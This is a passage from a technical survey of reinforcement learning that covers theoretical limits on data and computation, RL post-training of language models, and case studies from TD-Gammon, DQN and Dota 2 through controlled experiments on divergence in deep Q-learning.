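*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) gives a more general answer using a quantity called the *decision-estimation coefficient*. Roughly, it measures how much reward a learner must give up to find out which of several candidate tasks it faces. A small coefficient rules out families of tasks like the tree, where nearly every episode earns nothing and eliminates only one candidate. The paper proves that a small coefficient is necessary and sufficient for data-efficient learning. The VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class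 of functions is, plays a similar role in supervised learning.

The upper and lower bounds don't quite match, because the upper bound also includes a term for estimating the task from data. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) narrowed other gaps but not this one. A forecaster would also need to specify the candidate tasks before calculating the coefficient, which is presumably very hard for a neural network in a realistic setting.

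### Enough data but too much computation

All of these results concern how much experience a learner needs, not how much computing time. A learner can have enough data to determine the best policy but no way to compute it in a reasonable time, just as the clues of a large puzzle can allow only one solution that nobody can find quickly.

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proof of a gap between the data and the computation needed for RL with linear function approximation. A polynomial amount of data is enough to solve the tasks it studies, which have deterministic transitions, a constant number of actions, and optimal values that are exactly linear. But the proof turns logical formulas with at most one solution into such tasks, so a fast learning algorithm would also solve the formulas quickly. That would make the complexity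 classes NP and RP equal, which computer scientists widely believe is false. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) showed, under a stronger assumption, that the time needed is exponential in both the number of features and the horizon. Linear regression, the supervised counterpart, does not need much data or computation.

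Researchers have partly closed the gap between data efficiency and computational efficiency under Bellman completeness. Data-efficient methods keep track of every value function consistent with the data and act on the most optimistic one, but finding that function is a hard optimisation problem. Adding a bonus for rarely visited states takes less computation, but it breaks the linearity on which the condition depends. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, found the first polynomial-time algorithm for any constant number of actions, though its running time is exponential in that number. Mhammedi and colleagues removed this exponential dependence for tasks with deterministic transitions, allowing random rewards and starting states. Their algorithm builds a small set of policies that together reach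 every relevant direction of the feature space, then estimates rewards from the data they collect. The problem remains open for random transitions and many actions.

### Starting from a pretrained model

In the tree example, the learner starts with no idea where the reward is. A language model trained on human text already prefers some answers to others before RL begins, and theorists have recently studied how much this helps. They usually treat the whole answer to a prompt as one action with one reward. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's *response coverage* as the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability that it gives an optimal answer. This is the average number of attempts the model needs to produce an optimal answer, so lower is better. If a model succeeds one time in 10 on one prompt and one time in 1,000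 on another, its coverage is (10 + 1,000) / 2 = 505.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, found that good coverage isn't necessary for data efficiency but is necessary for computational efficiency. An algorithm that deliberately seeks informative answers can manage with a polynomial number of reward checks, even if the starting model, or base model, almost never gives the right one. But any such algorithm has to generate the answers that it wants to check. Foster and colleagues consider a single hidden answer with a high reward. The learner can search through possible parameter settings until one makes that answer likely, which takes time exponential in d, or it can sample from the base model until the answer appears. If the base model gives it once in 10,000 attempts, that takes about 10,000 samples. (A strong penalty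 for departing from the base model can lower this cost, because it also limits how far the best policy may depart.)

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit by generating many answers and checking few. It collects a varied set of answers, requesting a reward only when a new answer's features differ enough from those of the answers it already has, and then uses the rewards to learn which kinds of answer to favour. This is useful when answers are much easier to generate than to check, as when a human has to grade them. They also proved that changing the training objective alone can't achieve the same efficiency in polynomial time. The extra sampling has to happen when the model generates answers. In experiments, *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) found that deliberately seeking varied answers beat random sampling for most combinations of model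 and task.

Common methods don't explore in this way. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a policy-gradient method that rewards only a correct final answer. When the base model answers a prompt correctly with probability α, the number of reward checks needed grows roughly with 1/α. When the model does little better than random guessing, the number can be exponential in the length of the answer. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar contrast in practice. A model with about a 3.5% chance of producing the target behaviour learned it, and one with about a 0.5% chance failed, although the second model was also smaller.

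Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that when a checker judges each step of an answer, the amount of data needed grows only linearly with the answer's length. In the tree, a signal after each turn would reveal the whole path in 60 checks instead of up to 2⁶⁰ episodes. But it is difficult to find a checker that can judge an unfinished answer.

Huang and colleagues proved that good initial coverage can also disappear during training with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. Suppose a model gives the best answer (reward 1) with probability 10%, a good answer (0.9) with 70% and a bad one (0) with 20%. A policy-gradient step of size 1 raises the average reward from 0.73 to about 0.76, but it lowers the probability of the best answer to 9.7%, because the good answer is more common and so gains faster. In their construction, initial coverage is at most 6, but the best answer becomes exponentially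 rare while the average reward keeps rising, and the method then needs exponentially many steps to recover. Since they used exact gradients and a separate parameter for each answer, neither noise nor function approximation causes this failure.

A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow the final improvement is too weak to preserve the best answer during training. Huang and colleagues instead apply a strong penalty for moving away from a recent copy of the model, and update that copy repeatedly. They proved that with this change, simplified versions of PPO and GRPO, two policy-gradient methods commonly used for language models, reach near-optimal policies using an amount of data that depends on the base model's coverage.

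These proofs about pretrained models mostly assume frozen features, so they don't cover the full training of a large network. They do suggest a useful measurement. Before anyone pays for RL on a new kind of task, forecasters can sample a base model on it many times and count the successes.

### Whether real tasks resemble the worst cases

Du and colleagues argue that their examples aren't unusual, because almost any choice of random features makes the tree hard. This shows that the result doesn't depend on specially chosen features, but not that rewards in real tasks are as hard to find as they are in the tree.

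Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested this on 155 tasks drawn from Atari games, Procgen (a set of generated video games) and MiniGrid (small grid worlds). They listed every state of each task, up to tens of millions, to calculate the bounds exactly. Earlier bounds on the required data correlated poorly with whether deep RL succeeded.

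A simpler property did better. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the value of each action assuming the learner would act at random afterwards. Always choosing the action with the highest value by this measure was optimal in about two-thirds of the tasks. They then ran PPO on each task for up to 5 million steps.

| Choosing by random-play values is optimal | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
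|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 tasks | 24 tasks |
| No | 15 tasks | 36 tasks |

In some tasks, a learner can tell which move is better from the results of random play, so it doesn't have to find a long, exact sequence of actions by luck. PPO succeeded on 77% of these tasks and 29% of the others.

The property isn't sufficient by itself. In the 60-turn tree, the correct first turn also has a higher value under random play, but only by 1 in 2⁵⁹, which is too small to detect in any feasible number of episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore defined the *effective horizon*, which combines how many steps ahead a learner must search exhaustively with how many random continuations it needs to compare the results. Bounds based on it predicted how much data PPO and DQN needed better than earlier bounds did. They also predicted the effects of adding intermediate rewards and starting from a pretrained policy.

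This is good evidence that common benchmarks are much easier than the worst case, but weaker evidence about other tasks. All 155 tasks were deterministic and lasted at most 200 steps, and a learner can solve a deterministic task by memorising a sequence of actions, without generalising. Researchers may also have adopted these benchmarks partly because existing methods could make progress on them. Writing a long mathematical proof that is checked only once, at the end, is much closer to the tree, unless the starting model already gives each correct step a reasonable probability.

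## Single demonstrations, from backgammon to robots

Laidlaw and colleagues could count successes across 155 tasks, but for most of the field's history, researchers had to judge RL with function approximation from a few famous programs and a few published failures. Like case reports in medicine, these can prove that an outcome is possible but show little about how common it is.

### TD-Gammon

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, had a neural network learn backgammon by playing against itself. His early paper *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* treated it as an open question whether such methods could work on complex real-world problems. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) later noted that RL had produced few practical successes on large problems. The untrained network also played at random, so its early games often lasted hundreds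 or even thousands of moves, while games between people usually take 50 to 60.

The program, TD-Gammon, scored the position after each legal move and played the move with the highest score. After every move, temporal-difference learning shifted its earlier estimates towards the estimate for the new position, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. It therefore combined function approximation and bootstrapping, but it learned on-policy, so it lacked the third part of the deadly triad. (The 1997 convergence theorem still wouldn't cover it, because the network was nonlinear and the policy kept changing.)

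The first networks received only the positions of the checkers, and Tesauro found it surprising that they learned much at all. The best of them had 40 hidden units, the internal nodes between input and output, and played 200,000 games. It played about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and won the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. Larger networks and longer training both improved play. TD-Gammon itself also used Neurogammon's hand-designed features, and versions from 2.0 onward added a short search over possible continuations.

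Against top players, TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games in 1991, version 2.0 lost 7 over 38 games in 1992, and version 2.1 lost 1 over 40 games. These matches are too short to establish that the program equalled its opponents. Even if every game were worth one point, luck would typically move a 40-game total by about six points, and many games are worth more. Expert analysis is better evidence. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's ten best players, examined dozens of the program's games and had a computer play out the difficult positions thousands of times. He concluded that TD-Gammon's positional judgment was far better than his own. After the program's analysis favoured a different opening move, tournament players also abandoned the one they had preferred for 30 years.

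The program played this well even though its estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than the difference between many good and bad moves. Tesauro's explanation is that the positions it compares are nearly alike, so the network misjudges them by about the same amount. If two positions are worth 0.30 and 0.27 and the network estimates 0.42 and 0.39, it still picks the better one. The theorems on linear learning bound the error in the estimated values, so a method can make better decisions than those bounds suggest.

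### Was backgammon a special case?

Early attempts to repeat the feat in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues write in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) that this led to a widespread belief that the approach worked only in backgammon.

Tesauro had given reasons why backgammon might suit the method. The dice force the learner into varied positions, whereas a program that plays itself at a deterministic game may see only a narrow set. Checkers move backwards only when an opponent hits them, so even random games end and produce a result to learn from. The chance of winning changes smoothly from one position to the next. A simple weighted sum of the checker positions already plays better than a typical human beginner, which gives the network a good start before it learns anything subtler. He guessed that in chess or Go such a sum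 might play substantially worse than a beginner.

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested the idea by removing RL. They took a network with 3,980 weights, all starting at zero, and repeatedly played it against a copy with small random changes. When the copy won enough games, they moved the weights 5% of the way towards it. After 100,000 rounds the network won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good public program, and their best network won about 45%. They believed this performance matched that of Tesauro's 1992 networks, and concluded that the game, together with self-play, was the main cause of his success. In their network's games, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85% as long as the two sides could still hit each other. A learner could therefore gain something from almost every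 move, whereas in many other tasks an early blunder settles the result.

The comparison with the 1992 networks was wrong. In *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, Tesauro (1998) ran those networks against Pubeval under the same conditions. The one with 20 hidden units, as in Pollack and Blair's design, won 55.7% of its games. He estimated the difference between this network and theirs at 400 to 550 rating points, roughly the gap between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, his best score was 41%, and the weights stayed so small that the network was in effect computing a weighted sum of its inputs.

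Both sides seem to have been partly right. Backgammon is forgiving enough that random changes to a network can reach a respectable level, which supports the view that the game is a special case. But temporal-difference learning captured nonlinear structure that the random changes did not, so the success was partly due to the method. Larger networks also did better. Tesauro's networks with 10, 20 and 40 hidden units won 50.7%, 55.7% and 60.2% of their games.

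### The failures of 1995 and the successes of 1996

While TD-Gammon was approaching championship level, other researchers were failing at far smaller tasks. Gordon's *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* (1995) describes the experimental record as one of "notable successes and notable disappointments".

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Boyan and Moore, 1995) reports the best-known disappointments. In one of its tasks, the learner crosses a square in short steps towards a goal in one corner, with a penalty of 0.5 per step. The correct total penalty from any point is exactly linear, 20 − 10x − 10y, so a simple approximator should have learned it easily. Boyan and Moore gave their algorithm a complete model of the task and a fixed sample of states. In each round, the algorithm computed a bootstrapped target for every state in the sample, then fitted the approximator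 to all the targets.

A quadratic approximator diverged because it couldn't fit the estimates in the intermediate rounds, although it can represent the final answer perfectly. After 12 rounds, the correct estimate of the remaining penalty is 6 for every state at least 12 steps from the goal and falls towards 0 only near the goal. A quadratic surface can't be flat across the middle and also bend down at one corner, so the fitted surface dips at the opposite corner too. In the next round, moving further from the goal appears to reduce the penalty for states near that opposite corner, so the dip deepens, and the final policy leads away from the goal.

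Boyan and Moore report eight combinations of task and approximator. Four diverged, two converged as hoped, and two reached a good policy although the intermediate estimates were wrong, which Boyan and Moore call "lucky". The neural network diverged on two of its three tasks. One was the car on a hill, now usually called mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to back up one slope to gain speed for the other. Boyan and Moore blamed one-step bootstrapping. Their own algorithm verified each estimate by following the current policy to the goal, and it found near-optimal policies in all eight cases.

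A year later, Sutton (1996) reported good results on all of these tasks and on a larger one, in a paper with the same main title. He used *sarsa*, which resembles Q-learning but estimates the values of the policy the learner is following. His approximator laid several offset grids over the state space and gave each cell its own weight. A state's estimate is the sum of the weights of the cells it falls in, one per grid, so an update changes the estimates only for nearby states.

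| | Boyan and Moore | Sutton |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Fixed sample of states and a known model | States met during trial and error |
| Approximator | Mostly global, such as polynomials and a neural network | Overlapping grids with local effects |
| Values estimated | Those of the best policy | Those of the current policy |
| Bootstrapping | After every single step | Partial (λ = 0.9 in the main runs) |

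Sutton considered the first two differences the most important. The 1997 theorem on linear learning gives some reason to credit the on-policy data. A local approximator was not enough by itself, because one of Boyan and Moore's approximators was also local and still diverged when they added puddles that carried a penalty to the square. But Sutton changed at least four things at once, so the two papers can't show which changes prevented divergence.

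They also appear to disagree about actual outcomes, but they measured different things. Boyan and Moore used actual outcomes as their remedy and checked whether the final policy was any good. Sutton found that learning from actual outcomes alone (λ = 1) gave the worst performance, but on the two tasks they shared, he averaged performance over the first 20 or 40 trials, which rewards fast learning. Learning from actual outcomes could easily be both more stable and slower. His conclusion that RL can work robustly with function approximators is fair for his set-up, but four small simulated tasks don't support much more.

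### Atari from the screen

Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described opinion before their Atari work in similar terms. Earlier researchers had shown that Q-learning *could* diverge when combined with a nonlinear approximator or off-policy data, and most of the field then turned to linear approximators, which have better guarantees. The counterexamples of the 1990s apparently discouraged people from finding out how common divergence was on ordinary tasks. Mnih and colleagues also wondered what two decades of better hardware might add to TD-Gammon's approach.

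Their system, DQN, shrinks each screen to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four so that the network can detect motion. Two layers apply small filters across the images, a third combines the results in 256 units, and the output layer gives one value estimate for each possible action. The dimensions they report imply about 680,000 weights for a game with 18 actions. Over the first million frames of training, the share of actions chosen at random falls from 100% to 10%. DQN stores the last million frames of experience and trains on random batches of 32 transitions.

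They chose this replay memory partly to prevent a feedback loop. If the network currently rates moving left highest, new data come mostly from the left of the screen, and the data shift to the right if the network starts to rate moving right highest. Training on a mixture of old and new experience smooths these swings. But replay requires off-policy learning, which is why they chose Q-learning. Using replay to reduce one source of instability therefore completed the deadly triad. The 2013 algorithm computed targets with the same network it was updating, and the 2015 version added the separate target network.

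With one design and one set of hyperparameters, DQN beat all previous learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. Using the same settings throughout limited how far the designers could adjust the system to each game. They did change the rewards during training, counting every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. This let a single step size work for all seven games, but it meant DQN could not tell large rewards from small ones. Each run used 10 million frames, which is at least 46 hours of play at 60 frames a second.

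This result refutes the claim that Q-learning with a large network must diverge on realistic inputs. It can't show which component kept the estimates from diverging, because that takes experiments that change one component at a time.

The choice of games also mattered. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) addressed Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are so rare that occasional random actions hardly ever find them. It improved substantially on earlier results by starting the learner from points that human players had reached. A reader who knew only Montezuma's Revenge would have thought DQN nearly useless, but the first seven games showed no sign of this difficulty. Agent57 later did well even on games like these, but it needed far more experience.

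### AlphaGo and Dota 2

AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol by four games to one, is weaker evidence about RL alone than its fame suggests. According to Brundage (2016), *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before that match, a team of 15 to 20 people trained it first on a large set of human games and then by self-play. It combined its networks with a search over future moves, and the search used some hand-crafted features. The largest version ran on 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs. On one GPU and 48 CPUs, it was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs, so hardware alone accounted for the difference between amateur and professional strength.

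Brundage also questioned how surprising the result was. He knew of no rigorous survey behind the claim that experts had expected it to take another decade, and a simple extrapolation from 2011 had missed the date by only one year. He therefore thought observers should adjust for hardware, data and effort before inferring progress in algorithms. In 2016 nobody knew whether the program needed the human games. Plaat's textbook records that computers have since taught themselves chess and Go well enough to beat world champions, so neither game required human examples.

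Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight over a large map for about 45 minutes. In August 2017 a program by OpenAI went undefeated against several professionals in a one-on-one version of the game. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, was impressed but answered only "maybe" to the question of whether it was a step forward for machine learning. He distinguishes building such programs to prove that a computer can win from building them to develop new techniques. A team with the first aim has good reason to use any help available.

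The following June, OpenAI announced in *OpenAI Five* (2018) that a five-player version had beaten amateur teams. It wrote that RL researchers, including its own, had generally believed that "long time horizons would require fundamentally new advances", such as hierarchical RL, which breaks a long task into shorter ones. OpenAI had instead scaled up PPO, an existing policy-gradient method, using 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores to play 180 years' worth of games every day. It concluded that current algorithms could do more than researchers had thought, at least with enough scale and a reasonable way of exploring.

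This statement directly describes what researchers had expected, but OpenAI made it in retrospect, while announcing a success that looks more impressive if nobody expected it. The statement is more credible because OpenAI admits that it had shared the belief. However, OpenAI gives no figures on how many researchers held this view or how confident they were.

The post also describes how much help the system had:

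- People wrote the rules for buying items and choosing skills, and the system did not learn them.
- The reward included wealth, kills and other measures that human players track, so the learner didn't have to wait for the end of the game.
- The rules excluded most of the game's heroes and several elements central to professional play.
- At the start of each training game, a penalty kept heroes in assigned parts of the map, which forced the system to try different strategies.

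To measure how much the detailed reward mattered, OpenAI also trained the one-against-one program with a reward only for winning or losing. Training was about ten times slower, and the program reached the level of semi-professionals instead of beating the best players. That is a good result for such a sparse signal, but the one-against-one game is much simpler than the full game.

The discount factor, γ, also limits what the result shows about long horizons. OpenAI raised γ to 0.9997 per move, which halves the weight of a reward for every five minutes of delay. A full game has about 20,000 moves, so at the first move, a reward at the end of the game counts for 0.9997²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 0.25%, of its value. The system planned over minutes, far longer than the horizons of half a second to 46 seconds in the earlier work that OpenAI cites. Intermediate rewards covered much of the gap between this horizon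 and the length of a full game.

In August 2018 the system lost both of its matches against professional teams. On April 13, 2019, after more training, it beat the world champions. By then it had played about 45,000 years of Dota, up from 10,000 when it lost, and OpenAI reported that it won 99.9% of games against the earlier version. OpenAI's *Dota 2 with large scale deep reinforcement learning* (2019) attributes the win to existing techniques, used at larger scale over ten months of training. This is strong evidence that additional training kept improving the system on this one task. It is only weak evidence about whether Q-learning is stable, because the system was trained with PPO, which learns mainly from data that its current policy has just produced.

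### From simulation to physical control

A thousand robots working day and night would need 45 years to gather as much experience as the final Dota 2 system. Tesauro warned in 1995 that applications such as robot control might not allow unlimited simulated practice, and he advised researchers to begin with tasks they could simulate.

The larger task in Sutton's 1996 paper was of this kind. The *acrobot* is a two-link robot that hangs from a bar like a gymnast and has a motor only at its middle joint. The learner has to swing the feet above the bar. Sutton simulated the robot from exact equations of motion, and the learner chose a torque five times a second. He designed 48 overlapping grids by hand, with 18,648 cells in total. Some grids ignored one or more of the four state variables, which kept the number of cells manageable. The learner succeeded reliably over ten runs. But a simulated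 robot has no worn joints or late sensor readings, and restarting it after a failed swing takes no effort.

Researchers working with real equipment simplified the problem in other ways. Mnih and colleagues describe earlier work that used *neural fitted Q-learning*, a predecessor of DQN, to control simple physical systems from camera images. The earlier researchers first trained a separate network to compress each image into a few numbers, then applied RL to those numbers. The method worked, but the compression left RL with only a small problem to solve.

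A policy trained in simulation can also fail by relying on details that the simulator gets wrong. One remedy is to randomise the simulator's properties during training. OpenAI's first one-against-one Dota program beat scripted opponents but faltered against people. It began to beat people when OpenAI varied the units' health, speed and other properties during training. OpenAI's robotics team used similar randomisation to transfer policies from simulation to physical robots. If the simulated friction and weight vary widely enough, a real robot's values may fall within the range used in training. But engineers have to know which properties to vary, and by how much.

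Rawat (2026) concludes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that RL's successes depend on accurate simulators and that small implementation choices can determine whether an algorithm converges or diverges. Anyone forecasting AI progress in physical work therefore has to estimate how quickly people can build adequate simulators, as well as how quickly compute grows.

### What the published record leaves out

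Suppose 40 groups each try a method that works on one task in ten. Four succeed and publish. Of the 36 that fail, only two publish. A reader then finds four successes in six reports and may put the success rate at 67% instead of 10%.

Nobody knows how often RL attempts fail, but there is some evidence of failures missing from the literature. Plaat mentions many master's theses by stubborn students whose neural networks failed at games before 2013. Boyan and Moore inferred from the lack of impressive results in other games that TD-Gammon's approach didn't always work. That inference is reasonable but weak, since a lack of results can also mean that few people tried.

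Pollack and Blair are unusually open about what happened after their first success. In that run, they raised the number of wins required of a challenger at two points, which they chose by watching the run. When they trained ten more networks with the same schedule, only one was competitive. They then tied the schedule to how often challengers were winning, and all of the next ten networks were competitive. If they had published only the first run, readers couldn't have known that its schedule suited few others. Their method wasn't RL, but the same problem can happen with any method with adjustable settings.

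Failures are hard to interpret too. OpenAI found serious bugs in the system that had beaten amateur teams, including one that heavily penalized heroes for reaching level 25. Another system may fail because of such a bug, and its designers may then blame the algorithm. While a success proves that at least one combination of method, settings and task works, a failure usually proves only that one attempt didn't, unless someone can trace the cause, as Boyan and Moore did for the quadratic approximator.

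Pollack and Blair recommended testing the weakest possible algorithm on any task where a learning method has succeeded, so that the method is credited only with what it adds. Developers of the most expensive demonstrations can rarely afford many such tests. OpenAI's trial with a win-or-lose reward was close to one, but it changed only the reward and used the simpler version of the game.

Well-known RL results are also selected for being surprising. People retell the stories of TD-Gammon, DQN and Dota 2 because the results were better than many researchers had expected, but nobody announces a project that was confidently expected to succeed and quietly failed. These successes alone therefore can't show that experts are usually too pessimistic about RL. Testing that would require collecting experts' predictions before the results are known and including the projects that failed.

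## Controlled experiments on runaway value estimates

Hado van Hasselt and colleagues at DeepMind ran controlled experiments on DQN to find out how often value estimates run away in ordinary training and which design choices prevent it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* reports the results of more than 57,000 training runs.

### 336 versions of DQN

Van Hasselt and colleagues varied four parts of the system:

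- the number of real rewards in each target before an estimate takes over (1, 3 or 10), which controls how much the learner bootstraps
- the size of the network (four sizes)
- the way replay picks past transitions (seven versions), which controls how off-policy the updates are
- the network or networks that supply the estimate in the target (four versions)

These choices combine into 336 settings. Each setting was tested on 57 Atari games with three random seeds. A run lasted about 20 million frames, or nearly four days of play at 60 frames a second.

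Nobody knows the correct values for an Atari game, so van Hasselt and colleagues checked whether estimates fell outside the possible range. DQN clips every reward to between −1 and 1, and the discount factor γ was 0.99. A learner that earned the maximum reward at every step forever would collect a discounted total of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Any estimate above 100 or below −100 must therefore be wrong, and they call this *soft divergence*. The test is lenient, because a learner could estimate 90 for a position worth 5 and still pass.

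No run became unbounded, which here means that no estimate overflowed the computer's number format. This is only limited reassurance, because Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the weights, limits each change to a weight to roughly the step size. The step size was 0.0001, and a run contained only about 1.2 million updates. Under these conditions, estimates can become absurd but can hardly keep multiplying by a constant factor until they overflow, as they would in the two-state example. Soft divergence, the more informative measure, was common.

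### Overestimation and the choice of target

Plain Q-learning computes its target from the highest estimate for any next action, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. In three cases out of four, at least one error is +1, so the higher estimate averages 0.5. If the same bias enters at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, bootstrapping raises the estimate until it levels off at 0.99 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 49.5, far above the true value of 0. Because the error stops growing, overestimation is a different problem from divergence, although it can push estimates in the same direction.

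*Double Q-learning* proposes picking the next action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another. In the example, if the two sets have independent errors, the second estimate of the chosen action averages 0, the correct value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports that overestimation on Atari was more common and more severe than researchers had acknowledged. It introduces Double DQN, which needs no extra network because it uses the existing target network as the second set of estimates.

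Double DQN reduces overestimation and also takes its values from a network that changes only at intervals, and either could help. To separate the two effects, van Hasselt and colleagues added an "inverse" version that swaps the roles of the two networks.

| Target | Picks the next action | Values that action | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | current network | current network | 61% |
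| Inverse double Q-learning | target network | current network | 33% |
| Target Q-learning | target network | target network | below 33% |
| Double Q-learning | current network | target network | about 10% |

The inverse version gets its values from the network being updated, so it probably does better than plain Q-learning because it reduces overestimation. The further drop with double Q-learning suggests that slowly changing values provide a separate benefit.

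Double DQN doesn't remove all of the bias. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) point out that it trains only one value function. Its target network is an older copy of the same network, so the two sets of estimates share many errors. They trained two value functions instead, which reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games. Their system also relied on other stabilising measures, including making fewer updates for the same amount of experience and refreshing the target network less often.

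### The three parts of the triad

The next table gives soft-divergence rates for the other three parts that van Hasselt and colleagues varied. Each rate is averaged over all the remaining settings.

| Change | Plain Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 real reward per target to 10 | 94% → 21% | also falls |
| From the smallest network to the largest | 53% → 67% | stays near 10% |
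| From no prioritisation to the strongest | 52% → 77% | 2% → 23% |

On Atari, targets with ten real rewards were enough to prevent most of the soft divergence, even though the estimate in each target still had a weight of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. In the two-state example, a learner that updates only the first state would need targets with 69 real rewards to stop diverging.

*Prioritised replay* picks transitions more often if the gap between target and estimate was large when the learner last used them. At the strongest setting, a transition with ten times the gap is 100 times as likely to be picked. This makes learning more off-policy. A standard correction gives frequently picked transitions less weight in the update, and leaving it out raised the share of diverging runs by up to ten percentage points.

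The experiments supported five of the paper's six hypotheses, but not the one about network size. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to diverge less, because a network with enough capacity to store each state's value almost separately should behave more like a table. With plain Q-learning, however, the largest network diverged more often than the smallest, though it had eight times as many units in each hidden layer.

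The 61% average includes many settings that few people would choose, so an engineer should not expect that rate in practice. With double Q-learning and no prioritisation, only 2% of runs showed soft divergence. Any single rate that a forecaster quotes from this experiment depends mostly on the mix of settings tested.

### Divergence and playing strength

Soft divergence was often temporary. Estimates frequently climbed above a million early in a run, then fell back below 100. A learner can therefore recover from absurd estimates, although it may waste experience before then.

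Settings with unrealistic estimates tended to score worse. For each setting and repeat, Van Hasselt and colleagues took the largest estimate in each of the 57 games and compared the median of these with the median score. This correlation between settings doesn't establish that high estimates caused the low scores. For example, targets with only one real reward might destabilise the estimates and also slow learning for some other reason. Some plain Q-learning runs had estimates of around 1,000 but played reasonably well, apparently because the estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. TD-Gammon had played well with inaccurate estimates for a similar reason.

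The best-scoring setting used plain Q-learning, the target most prone to divergence, with ten real rewards per target, a large network and no prioritisation. Choosing a design only for stable estimates would have missed this setting. Its median score across the games was about 75, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player 100. Larger networks also generally scored better, even though they diverged more often under plain Q-learning.

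The runs lasted a tenth of the 200 million frames that MEME used. That was long enough to study early instability but not to reach the best scores of the time, and these rates exclude any divergence that starts later.

### Small tasks with known values

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019), Fu, Kumar and colleagues chose eight tasks small enough to solve exactly, including grid mazes, a pendulum and mountain car. They could therefore measure the error in the value estimates, instead of only noticing when estimates became impossible. Their method computes a set of targets, holds them fixed while fitting the network to them, and repeats. Boyan and Moore's quadratic approximator had diverged under much the same procedure.

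With neural networks, only 0.9% of the experiments diverged. This figure isn't comparable with the 61% on Atari, because Fu and colleagues used a different threshold, counting an experiment as divergent if its largest estimate exceeded ten times a reference value. Their method also holds targets fixed during each fit, as a target network does, and many of their experiments trained on every state in the task.

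They explain the low rate with a known bound. If every fit misses its targets by at most δ, the final error is at most δ / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 and every target fitted to within 0.1, the estimates end up within 10 of the correct values. A large network can usually fit closely, but nobody can know δ in advance.

An appendix also states that linear approximators cannot diverge without bound if every state and action has some weight in the fit, which appears to be a mistake. In the two-state example with equal weights, each round of fitting multiplies w by 1.2γ, or 1.188 when γ is 0.99. The fitting errors grow with w, so no fixed δ bounds them.

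In these tasks, larger networks were more stable and got closer to the correct values. Small networks ended up well short of the best values they could represent, because bootstrapping also requires the network to represent the intermediate estimates. Updating the targets more slowly helped the two smallest networks slightly, but the others usually did best with immediate updates. This suggests that a target network is most useful when the approximator is weak for its task.

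The results on training data fit theory less well. Linear learning is guaranteed to converge when its data come from the current policy, but when Fu and colleagues removed all sampling error, data spread broadly over states and actions worked better. The reward the learner earned had little relation to how much the data shifted between rounds. They conclude that broad coverage matters more than keeping the data close to the current policy.

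This could explain why prioritised replay sometimes helps even though it makes learning more off-policy. In the small tasks with sampled data, it raised the average return of a network with 64 units per layer from 0.23 to 0.49, where 1 is the return of the best policy. It did not work well on simulated robots, and strong prioritisation was associated with low scores on Atari.

### When an update reduces the error

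Learning settles with Gordon's averages because each update shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates by at least a fixed proportion. Such an update is a *contraction*. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, asked when a deep Q-learning update has this property. To a first approximation, they write the update as:

change in estimates = step size × K × D × (targets − estimates)

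Here K measures how much an update for one state and action changes the estimate for every other, and D gives how often each state and action appears in the data. The formula includes all three parts of the triad: function approximation in K, off-policy data in D and bootstrapping in the targets. When the values are stored in a table, updating one estimate doesn't change the others, which makes learning much easier to control.

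For linear approximators, the update is a contraction if the steps are small enough and, for every state and action:

total effect of updates elsewhere ≤ (1 − γ) / (1 + γ) × effect of its own updates

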